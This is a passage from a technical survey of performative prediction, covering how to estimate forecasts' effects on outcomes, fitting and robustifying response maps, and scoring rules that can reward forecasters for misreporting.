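An announcement's effect is also easier to measure when the forecast has only a few possible values. Suppose the service announces "short delays" for concerts with fewer than 10,000 visitors and "long delays" for the rest. Concerts with 9,900 and 10,100 visitors are almost alike but get different announcements, so a sudden change in delays at the cutoff must be an effect of the announcement, as long as nothing else changes there. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. The jump here is in the forecasts, unlike a jump in people's reactions, which can rule out a self-consistent forecast.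 To extend the result to concerts with 50,000 visitors, the service has to assume that the announcement has the same effect at every size.

### Simulated effects on census data

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions on census data about roughly 196,000 Californians. They trained one predictor on people's actual incomes and a second on randomly shuffled incomes, so that the two gave very different predictions. They then generated an artificial outcome for each person by adding together a linear function of the person's features, α times the prediction, and noise. They trained models on outcomes generated with the first predictor and tested them on outcomes generated with the second. For each setting, they compared a model that saw the recorded predictions with one that did not, over ten repetitions.

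When the first predictor was linear and deterministic, a model given its predictions as an input did worse than one without them. It attributed the whole outcome to the prediction and estimated the prediction's effect as 1 + α instead of α, which is three times the true effect when α is 0.5. The researchers then separately tried adding random noise to the predictor, giving it squared terms, and rounding its output to four values. In each case, the model given the predictions did as well as one trained directly on the test conditions, while the model without them got worse as α increased.

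In further tests with α at 0.5, even a little noise was enough. A neural network with three hidden units generated the outcomes, and complexity helped once the predictor was a larger network than that. With only 5,000 training records, errors grew larger and more variable as the new predictions moved away from the old ones. The researchers therefore recommend changing a predictor gradually and learning from each step.

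These experiments show that the method works with realistic amounts of data when its assumptions hold. The researchers wrote the reaction into the data, so the experiments cannot show that real people react this way. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the same choice for the whole field, where researchers can either deploy one model after another and record what happens or assume a formula for the distribution map.

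### Random forecasts in the field

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a simple test of whether predictions affect outcomes at all. One assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by tossing a coin and compares the outcomes of the two groups. If the event occurs with probability a in one group and b in the other, the estimated number of cases needed per group, at the usual 5% significance level, is

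N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

For the traffic service, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, N is 5.3. If the probabilities were 0.52 and 0.48, N would be about 1,200, and a service that makes one forecast a day would need more than six years to test both groups. A test of that size would still miss the effect about half the time, because the formula sets the average test result exactly at the threshold for significance.

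Gower-Winter and Krempl know of no dataset made for studying such effects, so they used one from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data, but they detected no effect in the women's. The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. A position on a web page is not much like a forecast, so the study mainly shows how much data is needed to detect a weak effect. The test can also miss an effect if a forecast makes the event more likely for some people and less likely for others, because the averages may not differ.

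A forecaster can also use random announcements to learn which announcement to make. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) shows that she can do this even if the full map is too complex to learn. The paper's algorithm produces a simpler model for choosing predictions, which performs about as well as the best rule in a given collection. The same model works for many goals, including contradictory ones such as making an event more likely and less likely. It would suit a system whose map stays private and that only has to choose an announcement, but it is less suitable for publication because its individual entries need not be true.

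Without randomisation, researchers have to rely on the other conditions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that in 2023 Perdomo and others used "predicting from predictions" to evaluate Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropout. If the warnings had worked, they should have proved partly wrong, because students with a high predicted risk would have received help and graduated. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as weak or no effects on student success. It also cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. That trial tested the advice and the predictions together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the predictions.

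### Borrowing effects from clinical trials

A response-conditional forecast requires evidence about responses rather than announcements. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the listed responses, as in the theorem of Boeken and colleagues, the forecaster can learn from occasions when any forecast, or none, was announced. But she must still rule out hidden factors that affect both the response and the outcome, which can be hard to do with medical records, for example.

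*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 4 million British patients to predict ten-year risks of cardiovascular disease. Its example is Jane, a 65-year-old with diabetes and raised blood pressure. An ordinary prediction model put her risk at 17.68% with blood pressure drugs and 15.32% without them, as if the drugs were harmful. This is presumably because doctors prescribe the drugs to people whose higher risk isn't fully captured in the records. When the researchers fixed the drugs' effect at a value from earlier medical evidence, her estimated risk was 12.79% with the drugs and 17.25% without.

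Importing the effect created a new problem at Jane's next visit. Her blood pressure had fallen, and the model now gave 11.05% with the drugs and 14.96% without. It had counted the drugs' benefit twice, once directly and once through her lower blood pressure. The researchers solved this by using her blood pressure from before treatment, which they could do only because they knew how the drugs work. They also tried another method of estimating treatment effects from the records, but the effects again came out in the wrong direction. Even with four million patients, the records lacked the necessary information about why doctors had treated some of them.

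*A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (Lin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) found only 13 health papers published up to 2019 with methods for such predictions. Ten estimated the interventions' effects from observational data, and the others took them from outside sources such as trials. Forecasters outside medicine rarely have such sources; nobody has run trials of bank-run forecasts, for example.

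### When everyone hears the same forecast

Most of this research is about separate predictions for many people, such as loan applicants. A public forecast reaches everyone at once, so an experiment on individuals can produce a wrong estimate of its effect. Suppose a navigation app warns one randomly chosen driver in a thousand of a jam. Those drivers divert, but the main road stays as crowded as before, so the warning seems to have no effect on jams, even though the same warning sent to all drivers might empty the road.

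Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume in their main results that one person's prediction does not affect another person's outcome, but they also analyse a case in which it does. In that case, each outcome depends on the person's own prediction with strength α and on the average prediction among the person's neighbours with strength β. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, changing only one person's prediction reveals an effect of 0.3, while changing everyone's by the same amount has an effect of 0.5. Data from a model applied to everyone can reveal the full 0.5 if neighbours are similar enough to get the same predictions and one of the three conditions holds.

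The assumption is reasonable for some online services. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a randomised experiment, run through a browser extension, in which moving the top search result down the page diverted up to 66% of its traffic. Search users generally don't see each other's clicks, so their reactions can count as separate observations. But drivers on one road affect each other, as do depositors at one bank, so a million drivers give the traffic service only one observation per evening.

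The people a forecaster can observe may also react differently from the rest of the public. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, consider an app whose makers want to learn about potential users from existing ones. In the worst case, the existing users make the app's predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite.

### A forecast that nobody can repeat

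Even a daily forecast produces only one history. *When are time series predictions causal?* (Carlson and Shephard, 2026) defines a separate potential outcome for every sequence of past choices. With two possible announcements a day, there are 8 possible histories after three days and 1,024 after ten. Carlson and Shephard prove that comparing predictions for two announcements gives the average causal effect under one main condition. Given the recorded past and present circumstances, the choice of announcement must be independent of the outcomes that would have followed each option. A service that chooses by coin toss every afternoon meets this condition, but one that acts on a police tip missing from its records may not.

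The service must also combine evidence from different evenings to estimate the effect, which is difficult if drivers' reactions change. For example, drivers may stop believing a service that makes random announcements. Economists call a related problem the Lucas critique: relations estimated under one policy may not hold under another because people adapt. Carlson and Shephard avoid this problem by assuming that the functions that produce the outcomes stay the same when the choice changes. This assumption is hard to justify for a service that has always announced single numbers and now wants to publish a map.

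Some forecasts can't be pooled with comparable cases. A newspaper may publish only one forecast about a particular bank, and a health agency can issue the first warning about a new disease only once. Comparing outcomes before and after such a forecast is unreliable because other things change too. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced algorithmic risk assessments in 2017, but they warn that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from those of wider reforms to the justice system.

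If the bank suffers a run after a 60% forecast, people will ask whether a 10% forecast would have prevented it. Even a perfect experiment on many similar banks might not answer this. Suppose half the banks given each forecast suffer a run. The forecast might make no difference to any bank, or every bank might suffer a run after one forecast but not the other. In the first case, this bank would have had a run anyway, and in the second, the 10% forecast would have prevented it. As *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* (2026) explains, nobody observes both outcomes for the same individual, so the answer depends on assumptions about how the two are related. The response map requires less because it gives only the chance of a run after each forecast, though for a unique bank even those chances cannot come from counting cases.

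The forecaster then has to rely on knowledge of how the outcome comes about, which she can divide into steps and look for evidence on each. Suppose the bank can pay out 25% of its deposits at short notice, and earlier runs suggest that depositors would withdraw between 10% and 40% after a 60% forecast of failure. She can get the first figure from the bank's accounts, but the bank would survive withdrawals at the low end of the range and fail at the high end, so the probability of failure that the map gives for this forecast could be almost anything. If the bank could pay out half its deposits, the same rough estimate of withdrawals would be enough to conclude that it would survive. The forecaster therefore needs precise knowledge of a step only where the outcome is close to a threshold.

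A limit on how strongly people react can also narrow the possible values of the missing entries. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a bound of this kind on the loss of an undeployed model. The bound is that model's loss on data from a deployed model, plus a margin proportional to the distance between the two models. The same idea works for a response map. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.25 after a forecast of 0.3, and can change by at most twice as much as the forecast does. After a forecast of 0.4, the chance must then be between 0.05 and 0.45. After a forecast of 0.9, it could be anything from 0 to 1. No such limit holds for drivers who all switch roads when the forecast reaches 0.5.

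Economic theory might help predict how people would have reacted to a forecast that was never announced, but it can be wrong about abrupt changes in behaviour. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, models in which everyone is perfectly rational and reacts in the same way produce sudden changes that often don't match what people do. A forecaster who relied on such a model could wrongly conclude that no self-consistent forecast exists, when people's more gradual reactions make one possible.

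## Fitting the map and the cost of getting it wrong

A forecaster who has observed only a few rows of a map can assume a formula for the whole map and estimate its unknown numbers from those rows. Machine learning researchers do this for the distribution map, which describes how the data depend on the model that is deployed. They usually want the map in order to find a model with a low loss, not to publish it, so they judge it by the choice it leads to rather than by its accuracy. They can make the right choice with a badly wrong map, or the wrong choice with a nearly correct one.

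### How much the forecaster knows at the start

Kehrenberg and colleagues classify methods by the access to the distribution map that they require. For the traffic service, the four levels would look like this:

| Level | What the forecaster has | Traffic service |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Expensive samples from real deployments | One evening of traffic after each announcement it makes |
| 1b | Cheap samples from a simulator whose workings she cannot see | A traffic simulation that it can run for any announcement |
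| 2a | A formula for how the forecast changes behaviour, plus data on the situation without a forecast | A formula for how many drivers divert, applied to records of ordinary evenings |
| 2b | A formula for the full distribution of outcomes | The probability of every possible delay after each announcement |

A real forecaster normally starts at level 1a, but many methods need more. Repeated retraining uses so many samples that it seems practical only with a simulator, and methods that calculate the best model directly need a formula. She can reach level 2a or 2b by fitting a formula to real samples, but the fit adds error. Kehrenberg and colleagues also note that earlier papers often left unclear whether their samples were meant to come from the world or from a simulation.

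### Deploy, fit, optimise

Lin and Zrnic (2024), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, set out a general procedure with three steps:

1. Deploy models picked at random from a wide range, and record the data that follow each one.
2. Choose a family of possible maps with an unknown parameter β, and find the β that best fits the records.
3. Calculate which model would have the lowest loss if the fitted map were true.

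Only the first step requires real deployments. The family in the second step usually comes from a theory of how people react. Suppose a bank lends to everyone whose credit score reaches a cutoff, and applicants can raise their scores by up to β points to reach it. If each score just below the cutoff used to have 2% of applicants, and 10% now score exactly at the cutoff, then β is 5. Lin and Zrnic prove a bound that implies 10,000 applicants are enough to estimate β to within 0.7 points with 95% confidence, if applicants really behave this way.

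Their example of a wrong family is a coin that reacts to forecasts. If the forecaster announces a probability p of heads, the true chance is

f(p) = 0.5 + μp + ηp².

She knows that her announcement affects the coin but doesn't know how, so she fits the straight line 0.5 + βp. If her announcements are spread evenly between 0 and 1, her estimate of β approaches μ + 0.75η as she collects more data. Under squared error, the best announcement according to the line is (1 − β)/(2 − 4β) if β is at most 1/3, and 1 if β is larger.

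Let μ be 0.1 and η be 0.2. Then β approaches 0.25, and the line recommends announcing 0.75:

| Announcement | True chance of heads | Chance on the fitted line | True loss | Loss on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.65 | 0.650 | 0.663 | 0.228 | 0.224 |
| 0.75 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.219 | 0.219 |
| 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.200 | 0.250 |

The line is never off by more than 0.05, so a reader of the published map would not go far wrong. But the lowest true loss comes from announcing 1, which the line makes look as bad as announcing 0.5. The line underestimates how strongly high forecasts push the coin towards heads. (Whether a forecaster should choose an announcement for that effect is a separate question.)

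She is also unlikely to notice the mistake, because with these numbers the line crosses the true curve at 0.75, the forecast she would choose using the line. If she announces 0.75 every day, heads will come up 68.75% of the time, exactly as the fitted map predicts.

### What more data can and cannot remove

Lin and Zrnic call the difference between the true loss of the chosen model and the lowest possible loss its excess risk, and prove that

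excess risk ≤ 2 (M + Sₙ).

M, the misspecification error, is the largest gap between a model's true loss and its loss on the best map in the family. It does not depend on the number of observations, n. Sₙ, the statistical error, comes from fitting the map to only n observations. For a broad class of problems, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor.

For the coin, M is 0.05, the gap at an announcement of 1. With unlimited data, the bound on the excess risk is therefore 0.1, while the actual excess is 0.019. After 100 tosses, the estimate of β has a standard error of about 0.08, enough to move the recommended forecast anywhere from 0.63 to 0.98. After 10,000 tosses, the range is 0.73 to 0.77. More data narrow the range around 0.75 but don't move the forecast closer to 1.

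The bound is often too loose to be reassuring. Suppose a map describes 90% of people correctly and the other 10% may behave in any way. For squared error, a version of the bound in the paper then allows an excess risk of 0.4, even with unlimited data. A forecaster who always announces 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 whatever the outcome, so her excess risk cannot exceed 0.25.

The alternative is to assume no formula. Bandit algorithms try different options and gradually abandon those that cannot be the best. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a version for performative prediction that uses the earlier bounds on undeployed models to reject some without trying them. Such an algorithm has no misspecification error, but Lin and Zrnic give its excess risk as roughly n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of model parameters.

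When d is 1, as for the coin, this rate is the same as for the fitted map, so a forecaster who announces a single number doesn't reduce the error any faster by assuming a formula. With ten parameters, though, cutting the statistical error of a fitted map to a tenth takes 100 times as many observations, while doing the same without a formula takes 100 billion times as many. No bank or traffic service could collect that much data, so even a poor formula will usually do better.

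Low average loss can also hide which people a wrong formula harms. Lin and Zrnic warn that a coarse model of people's reactions may misrepresent some demographic groups. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the standard assumption that applicants are perfectly rational leads to decision rules that burden them more than any of a broad class of other assumptions about their behaviour would.

### Preparing for a wrong map

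Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, expect the fitted map to be wrong, so they choose the model with the lowest worst-case loss. The worst case is taken over all maps that, for each model, predict data within a distance ρ of what the fitted map predicts. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the true map is within the allowed distance, the model's true loss cannot exceed its worst-case loss.

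A simplified version for the coin replaces this distance with a band of 0.05 on either side of the fitted line. For an announcement p above 0.5, the worst case is that heads are 0.05 less likely than the line predicts, which adds 0.05 × (2p − 1) to the loss. The best announcement then falls from 0.75 to 0.65. Its worst-case loss is 0.239, slightly better than the 0.244 for 0.75. But at high announcements, heads were actually more likely than the line predicted, so the cautious forecast of 0.65 has a true loss of 0.228, worse than the 0.219 for 0.75.

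The guarantee depends on ρ, which the data may not determine. Xue and Sun suggest choosing the smallest ρ that covers a prescribed set of possible maps, or trying several values on a small sample from the setting where the model will operate. The first option requires listing ways the map might be wrong, and the second requires some real reactions. Xue and Sun say the choice of ρ depends on how much risk the user will accept.

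### Confidence in the wrong target

Two papers from 2026 deal with how certain a forecaster can be of her estimates. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) covers estimates of the performatively stable model, which is the model that repeated retraining converges to. An ordinary confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in the latest sample. But errors in the previous model also affected the data in that sample, so they carry over into the next model.

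For example, suppose each retraining passes on 0.8 of the previous model's error, and the new sample adds an independent error with variance σ². The variance v of the total error then follows

v(next) = σ² + 0.64 v,

and settles at about 2.8σ². An interval that allows only for σ² and should contain the stable value 95% of the time will contain it only about 76% of the time. Collecting larger samples narrows the interval but leaves the 76% unchanged.

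To correct the interval, the forecaster must know how strongly the data respond to the model. Gao and colleagues estimate this by making small deliberate changes to the deployed model and measuring how the data shift. These measurements give the slope of the map near the models in use, so they don't need a formula for the whole map. Their theory covers a fixed number of deployments with a growing sample in each, which suits a government that can change a policy only a few times.

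Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, cover both the stable and the optimal model, with one forecaster or several competing ones. For the optimal model, they extend Lin and Zrnic's procedure, and their estimate of β is at least as precise as the original in large samples. However, their confidence intervals are for the model that is best according to the family of maps, which may not be the best in reality. With 10,000 tosses of the coin, an ordinary 95% interval for the recommended forecast runs from about 0.72 to 0.78. It correctly describes the uncertainty about 0.75, but the best forecast is 1. Zhang and colleagues argue that their method still works well for the true optimum if the misspecification is mild, but readers can't tell from the width of the interval whether the misspecification is mild.

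### Real records, simulated reactions

Lin and Zrnic tested their procedure on artificial data. In one experiment, the data shifted in proportion to the model's 5 or 10 parameters, plus a quadratic term that the fitted family left out. The excess risk of the fitted map quickly approached zero when the quadratic term was absent, but when it was present, the risk fell quickly and then leveled off at a value that reflected the term's size. A method that assumed no formula improved slowly, and one that only retrained soon settled on a suboptimal model.

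A second experiment used 5,000 simulated people who changed their features to get better scores. The fitted map assumed that the cost of a change grew with the square of its size. When the true exponent was 2.5 or 3, the procedure again settled on a model that was not the best. In both experiments, the researchers knew how the family of maps was wrong because they had built in the error.

Xue and Sun used real credit records for two of their three experiments, but again simulated the reactions. In the first, borrowers could change three of nine features. The fitted map used a reaction strength of 0.5, while the true strength varied around that value. The robust method's results varied less across the possible strengths, and it could improve more on the ordinary method's worst case when the range of strengths was wide. In the second, the map was right about two features and was based on the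 assumption that borrowers would not change the other seven. The ordinary method did better when this assumption was true, and the robust method had the better worst case when it was badly wrong.

The third experiment used an artificial population with a majority and a minority who needed different decision rules. Greater caution narrowed the gap between the two groups' losses but raised the average loss.

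Gao and colleagues tested their intervals on a synthetic population, on simulated interventions modelled on a study of schoolchildren, and on a system that chooses which language-model responses to sample and then learns from them. In the third test, the feedback comes from the software's own choice of data, so the test didn't require guessing how people would react. In all three tests, conventional intervals could contain the stable model much less often than they should.

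Rodemann and colleagues studied real changes in German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one changed feature 14 days later. The researchers assumed only that the reaction was continuous, without fitting a formula for it, and calculated how much worse a retrained model could do on the wider population than on the sample. With 95% confidence, the difference was at most 0.3 in logarithmic loss. Sampling accounted for 0.01 of this limit, and the 3% of people whose records had changed accounted for the other 0.29. A forecast of 50% for everyone has a loss of 0.69, so this is a weak guarantee for such a small change. The records also do not include the predictions that job centres might have used, so we cannot tell from them whether a forecast caused any of the changes.

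The bound also grows with the share of people who react, so the more a job centre's predictions help its clients, the less it can learn from those clients about new ones. Rodemann and colleagues recommend keeping the first model, which nobody had yet reacted to, and using later deployments to estimate how many people react.

Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that recorded a distribution map from real deployments. Such a record would cover only the models somebody had tried, would be useless for a different type of model, and might be expensive or unethical to collect. Collecting it could also take years, for example when bank customers are slow to adapt to a new credit model. The survey mentions two studies with real data for the simpler case in which predictions don't change people's features, but neither dataset is public.

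Field experiments on deployed systems usually compare two rows of a map without fitting the rest. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment that randomly varied whether judges received a risk score. Receiving the score had a negligible average effect on the judges' decisions. According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), field experiments on automated decision systems are only beginning, and few are of high quality.

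*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) also casts doubt on the idea of a fixed row. It followed a large randomised trial on an online recommender system for two months and found that the system's learning could outweigh and even reverse the intended effect. A map fitted to the first few days would have had the wrong sign. The basic theory of Perdomo and colleagues avoids this difficulty by assuming that the same model always produces the same data.

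### Better than no map?

An approximate map is worth having if it leads to a better result than the forecaster could get without one. Without a map of the coin, she could keep announcing the frequency of heads that her last forecast produced until it settled at the self-consistent 0.65, which has an excess risk of 0.028. Using the fitted line, even though it is wrong, reduces the excess risk by about a third, to 0.019.

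The improvement depends on how widely she experimented. If she had tried only announcements between 0 and 0.5, the line would have had a slope of 0.175 and led her to announce about 0.63. The excess risk would have been 0.029, slightly higher than without a map. A cautious forecaster who avoids extreme announcements will therefore learn least about the part of the map where the best announcement may lie.

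A straight line can do much more damage when the response jumps. In the traffic example, the chance of a jam is 0.8 for announcements up to 0.5 and 0.2 above that. A service that tried announcements spread evenly from 0 to 1 would end up with the line 0.95 − 0.9p:

| Announcement | True chance of a jam | Chance on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Just above 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
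| 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

No forecast is self-consistent, but the line implies that 0.5 is. The line's error is largest at 0.5, where it is 0.3 in either direction. Yet 0.5 has the lowest squared error under both the line and the true map, with a loss of 0.25. A service that only wanted to minimise its loss would therefore have chosen correctly, and comparing the expected loss with the actual loss would not reveal the line's error. If the service published the line as its map, however, a road authority would read that announcing 0.5 leads to a jam half the time, when it leads to one on four evenings out of five.

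The guarantees for fitted maps also fail at a jump. Suppose the service fits a step instead of a line and puts the cutoff at 0.48. Its map is right almost everywhere, but it is off by 0.6 for announcements between 0.48 and 0.5. Lin and Zrnic's statistical bound requires that a small error in β change the predicted data only slightly, which is not true when β is a cutoff. The bandit bound and the results of Gao and colleagues and Rodemann and colleagues require the data to change gradually as the model changes. The robust method still works in principle, but a band around the line wide enough to include the truth at 0.5 would have to run from 0.2 to 0.8.

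Knowing there is a single jump makes the problem much easier. The service could announce 0.5 for nine evenings, see whether most of them had jams, and then move halfway towards 1 if they did or towards 0 if they didn't. Seven rounds of this, or 63 evenings, would locate the cutoff to within 0.01 with a probability of about 87%, as long as drivers kept reacting the same way. If the service assumed a straight line instead, more evenings spread across the whole range would only make it more confident that 0.5 was self-consistent.

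## Whether a predictor can be paid to report the whole map honestly

A forecaster who knows every entry of a map may still publish a false map if it earns her more. A forecaster's pay often depends on a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. The rule is proper if a correct report earns the highest expected payment, and strictly proper if every other report earns less. These definitions assume that the forecast does not affect the outcome. Boeken and colleagues point out that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

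The Brier score is a common example. It equals −(f − y)², where f is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is p, the expected score is

−(f − p)² − p(1 − p).

The first term is the penalty for a wrong forecast. The second measures how hard the event is to predict, and runs from 0 when the outcome is certain to −0.25 when the chances are even. A forecaster with no influence can improve only the first term, so she does best to report f = p. But when people use her conditional forecasts to choose an action, she also influences which p applies, and she earns most if that p is close to 0 or 1.

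### Steering the reader to an easier question

Othman and Sandholm described this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), and Boeken and colleagues restate their example with the Brier score. To give it a setting, suppose a firm can launch one of two products. The first would succeed with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. The firm launches the product with the higher forecast and pays the forecaster for that forecast alone:

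| Forecasts for the two products | Product launched | Chance of success | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 (honest) | First | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | Second | 0.25 | −0.19 |

The forecaster earns more by understating the first product's chance of success, but this makes the firm half as likely to succeed. The firm won't find out, because it never launches the first product and her forecast for the second is correct. She could also have steered the firm by overstating the second product's chance, but the launch would then have tested her false forecast. A forecast of 0.6 for that product would have lowered her expected score to −0.31.

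A predictor has an incentive to report a false entry when the worse action is also the more predictable one. An action that almost always fails, for example, is very predictable. In the earlier traffic example, outcomes with chances of 0.8 and 0.2 are equally hard to predict, so a service that steers drivers away from the clear road with a false 0.9 neither gains nor loses by it.

In Hudson's medical example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Patients of a certain type die 90% of the time without extra care and 20% of the time with it, so no single forecast is correct. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which leaves these patients without extra care. Asking for two conditional forecasts doesn't help. The predictor scores best by forecasting a 90% risk of death without extra care and an even higher risk with it, so the doctors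 again withhold the care.

### Two impossibility results

Othman and Sandholm proved that other symmetric scoring rules have the same problem when the reader always takes the action with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, whichever ones the reader prefers. For this reader, no symmetric rule can guarantee both that an honest list earns the most and that an error in the tested entry earns less.

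Dropping the symmetry solves only part of the problem. Boeken and colleagues show that, with this kind of reader, the entries for untaken actions can affect a proper payment only by changing which action the reader takes. The forecaster can therefore write anything in those entries that leaves the reader's choice unchanged, without affecting her payment.

Boeken and colleagues prove a second impossibility result, for a payer who doesn't know how readers choose. If a slightly wrong forecast on an easy question can earn more than a perfect forecast on a hard one, the scoring rule cannot guarantee a correct figure even for the action that readers take. This holds even if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, which ensures that a correct list exists.

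The proof uses readers who choose the action with the more predictable outcome only when the forecast for that action is false. Suppose the firm launches the first product by default and switches to the second only if the forecast is at most 0.4 for the first and at least 0.4 for the second. An honest forecaster still scores −0.25. If she reports 0.4 for both, the firm launches the second product and she scores −0.21, even though her forecast for that product is 0.15 too high. Occasional random choices don't remove the incentive to report falsely. If the firm picks at random a third of the time, the honest report scores about −0.24 and the false one about −0.22.

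### A single number can also pay better if it is wrong

A single forecast has no untested entries, but a forecaster can still gain by misreporting it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, some response maps have exactly one self-consistent forecast but give a higher score to a different one. For a smooth map drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a self-consistent one strictly between 0 and 1.

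Suppose the chance of an event is 0.525 + 0.25p after an announcement of p. The self-consistent forecast is 0.7, with an expected Brier score of −0.21. Announcing 0.8 raises the chance to 0.725 and the expected score to −0.205. As with the biased coin earlier, exaggerating improves the score because it makes the event more predictable, even though the forecaster now overstates the chance by 0.075. Under the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues bound this error by the slope of the map times the distance between the forecast and one half. Here the bound is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, which equals the forecaster's error.

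To see how large such errors might be, they simulated events with five possible outcomes and random linear response maps. In the 948 runs that finished in time, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.100 away from the probabilities it produced and 0.152 away from the self-consistent forecast. (These distances combine the errors for all five outcomes by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.)

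For events with two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the payer likes, if she knows how steep the map can be. But the penalty for a misreport then varies widely with the probability. With a slope of up to 0.5 and a permitted error of 0.01, the same small misreport costs the forecaster about 360 times as much near a probability of two thirds as near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule gives the guarantee.

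### Taking every action some of the time

The firm could test both entries by occasionally launching the product that looks worse. As the last impossibility result shows, this isn't enough by itself. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011), proposed that the payer also divide each score by the probability with which she took the action. If P(a) is the probability of action a and S(a) is the expected score for its entry, the forecaster expects

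P(1) × S(1)/P(1) + P(2) × S(2)/P(2) = S(1) + S(2).

*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) explains that the action probabilities then cancel out of the expected score, so the forecaster gains nothing by making an action more likely.

Suppose the firm launches the product with the better forecast 90% of the time. Without the weights, the forecaster still does better by reporting 0.2 for the first product instead of her honest estimate of 0.5, since her expected score is −0.20 instead of −0.24. With the weights, her expected score is −0.44 if she reports honestly and −0.53 if she reports 0.2. The difference of 0.09 is the squared error of the false report, (0.5 − 0.2)², and is the same however rarely the firm experiments.

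To get good forecasts this way, the firm must sometimes launch a product that it expects to do worse, which lowers its average chance of success from 0.5 to 0.475. That may be worth accepting, but few governments would decide by lottery whether to impose distancing in an epidemic. The firm could launch the worse product less often, but if it does so only once in a thousand decisions, it must multiply the payment by 1,000 on that occasion, and almost all the forecaster's pay for that entry then depends on one event.

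Hudson adds that a human decision maker may be unable to commit to a sufficiently bad action and may not know the exact probability that she will choose each action. When an AI system learns from such payments, very small probabilities also require very large amounts of training data. Boeken and colleagues consider estimating the probabilities from observed choices, but it is unclear whether any estimate makes the payments right on average. The payer also usually doesn't control how people respond to a public forecast, so a newspaper, for example, can't make depositors choose at random.

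### Paying for success

The firm could instead pay the forecaster when the product it launches succeeds. In *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), Oesterheld and Conitzer studied payments that depend on the reader's *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is for the reader. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an honest forecaster expects 0.5. If she steers the firm to the second product, she expects only 0.25, so her interests now agree with the firm's.

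However, she earns just as much by reporting 0.9 and 0.1, or any other pair that puts the first product ahead. The payment therefore gives her a reason to recommend the better product but not to report her true probabilities. Boeken and colleagues add a small bonus for accuracy, equal to Δ times a strictly proper score between 0 and 1, where Δ is smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two actions. The bonus is then too small to make her prefer a worse action.

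In the example, the difference is 0.25, so Δ can be 0.2. With a score of 1 − (f − y)², the three reports earn:

| Forecasts for the two products | Payment for success | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 (honest) | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The forecaster now has a reason to report exactly 0.5 for the first product. But the firm must know in advance that the two products' chances of success are not too close. If they could be 0.50 and 0.49, Δ must be below 0.01, which leaves the forecaster very little reason to be accurate.

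A larger problem is that somebody must write down the utility. This may be simple for a firm that counts sales, but Hudson objects that it is often difficult elsewhere, and that an outcome may change what the decision maker wants or her ability to report it. The many readers of a public forecast may also want different things. For example, drivers will like a traffic service that earns a bonus for clear main roads, but residents of the side streets would have chosen a different bonus.

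### Paying only for the error

Another solution, suggested by Boeken and colleagues, is to make the payment independent of how difficult the question is. A forecaster who pays only the penalty (f − p)² gains nothing from an easier question. The paper calls this penalty, averaged over the actions that occur, the performative divergence.

The payer doesn't know p, or she wouldn't need the forecast, but she can estimate the penalty if several outcomes follow the same forecast. Suppose an action occurs n times and a share s of those cases succeed. The estimate is

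(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for chance variation in s. Suppose a chain of shops launches the first product in ten towns and it succeeds in five. A forecast of 0.5 gets a penalty of −0.03, which is a small reward, and a forecast of 0.2 gets 0.06. A single set of outcomes can be misleading, but over many sets a correct forecast averages a penalty of exactly zero. Boeken and colleagues confirmed in simulations with 2 to 46 observations that the estimate is unbiased.

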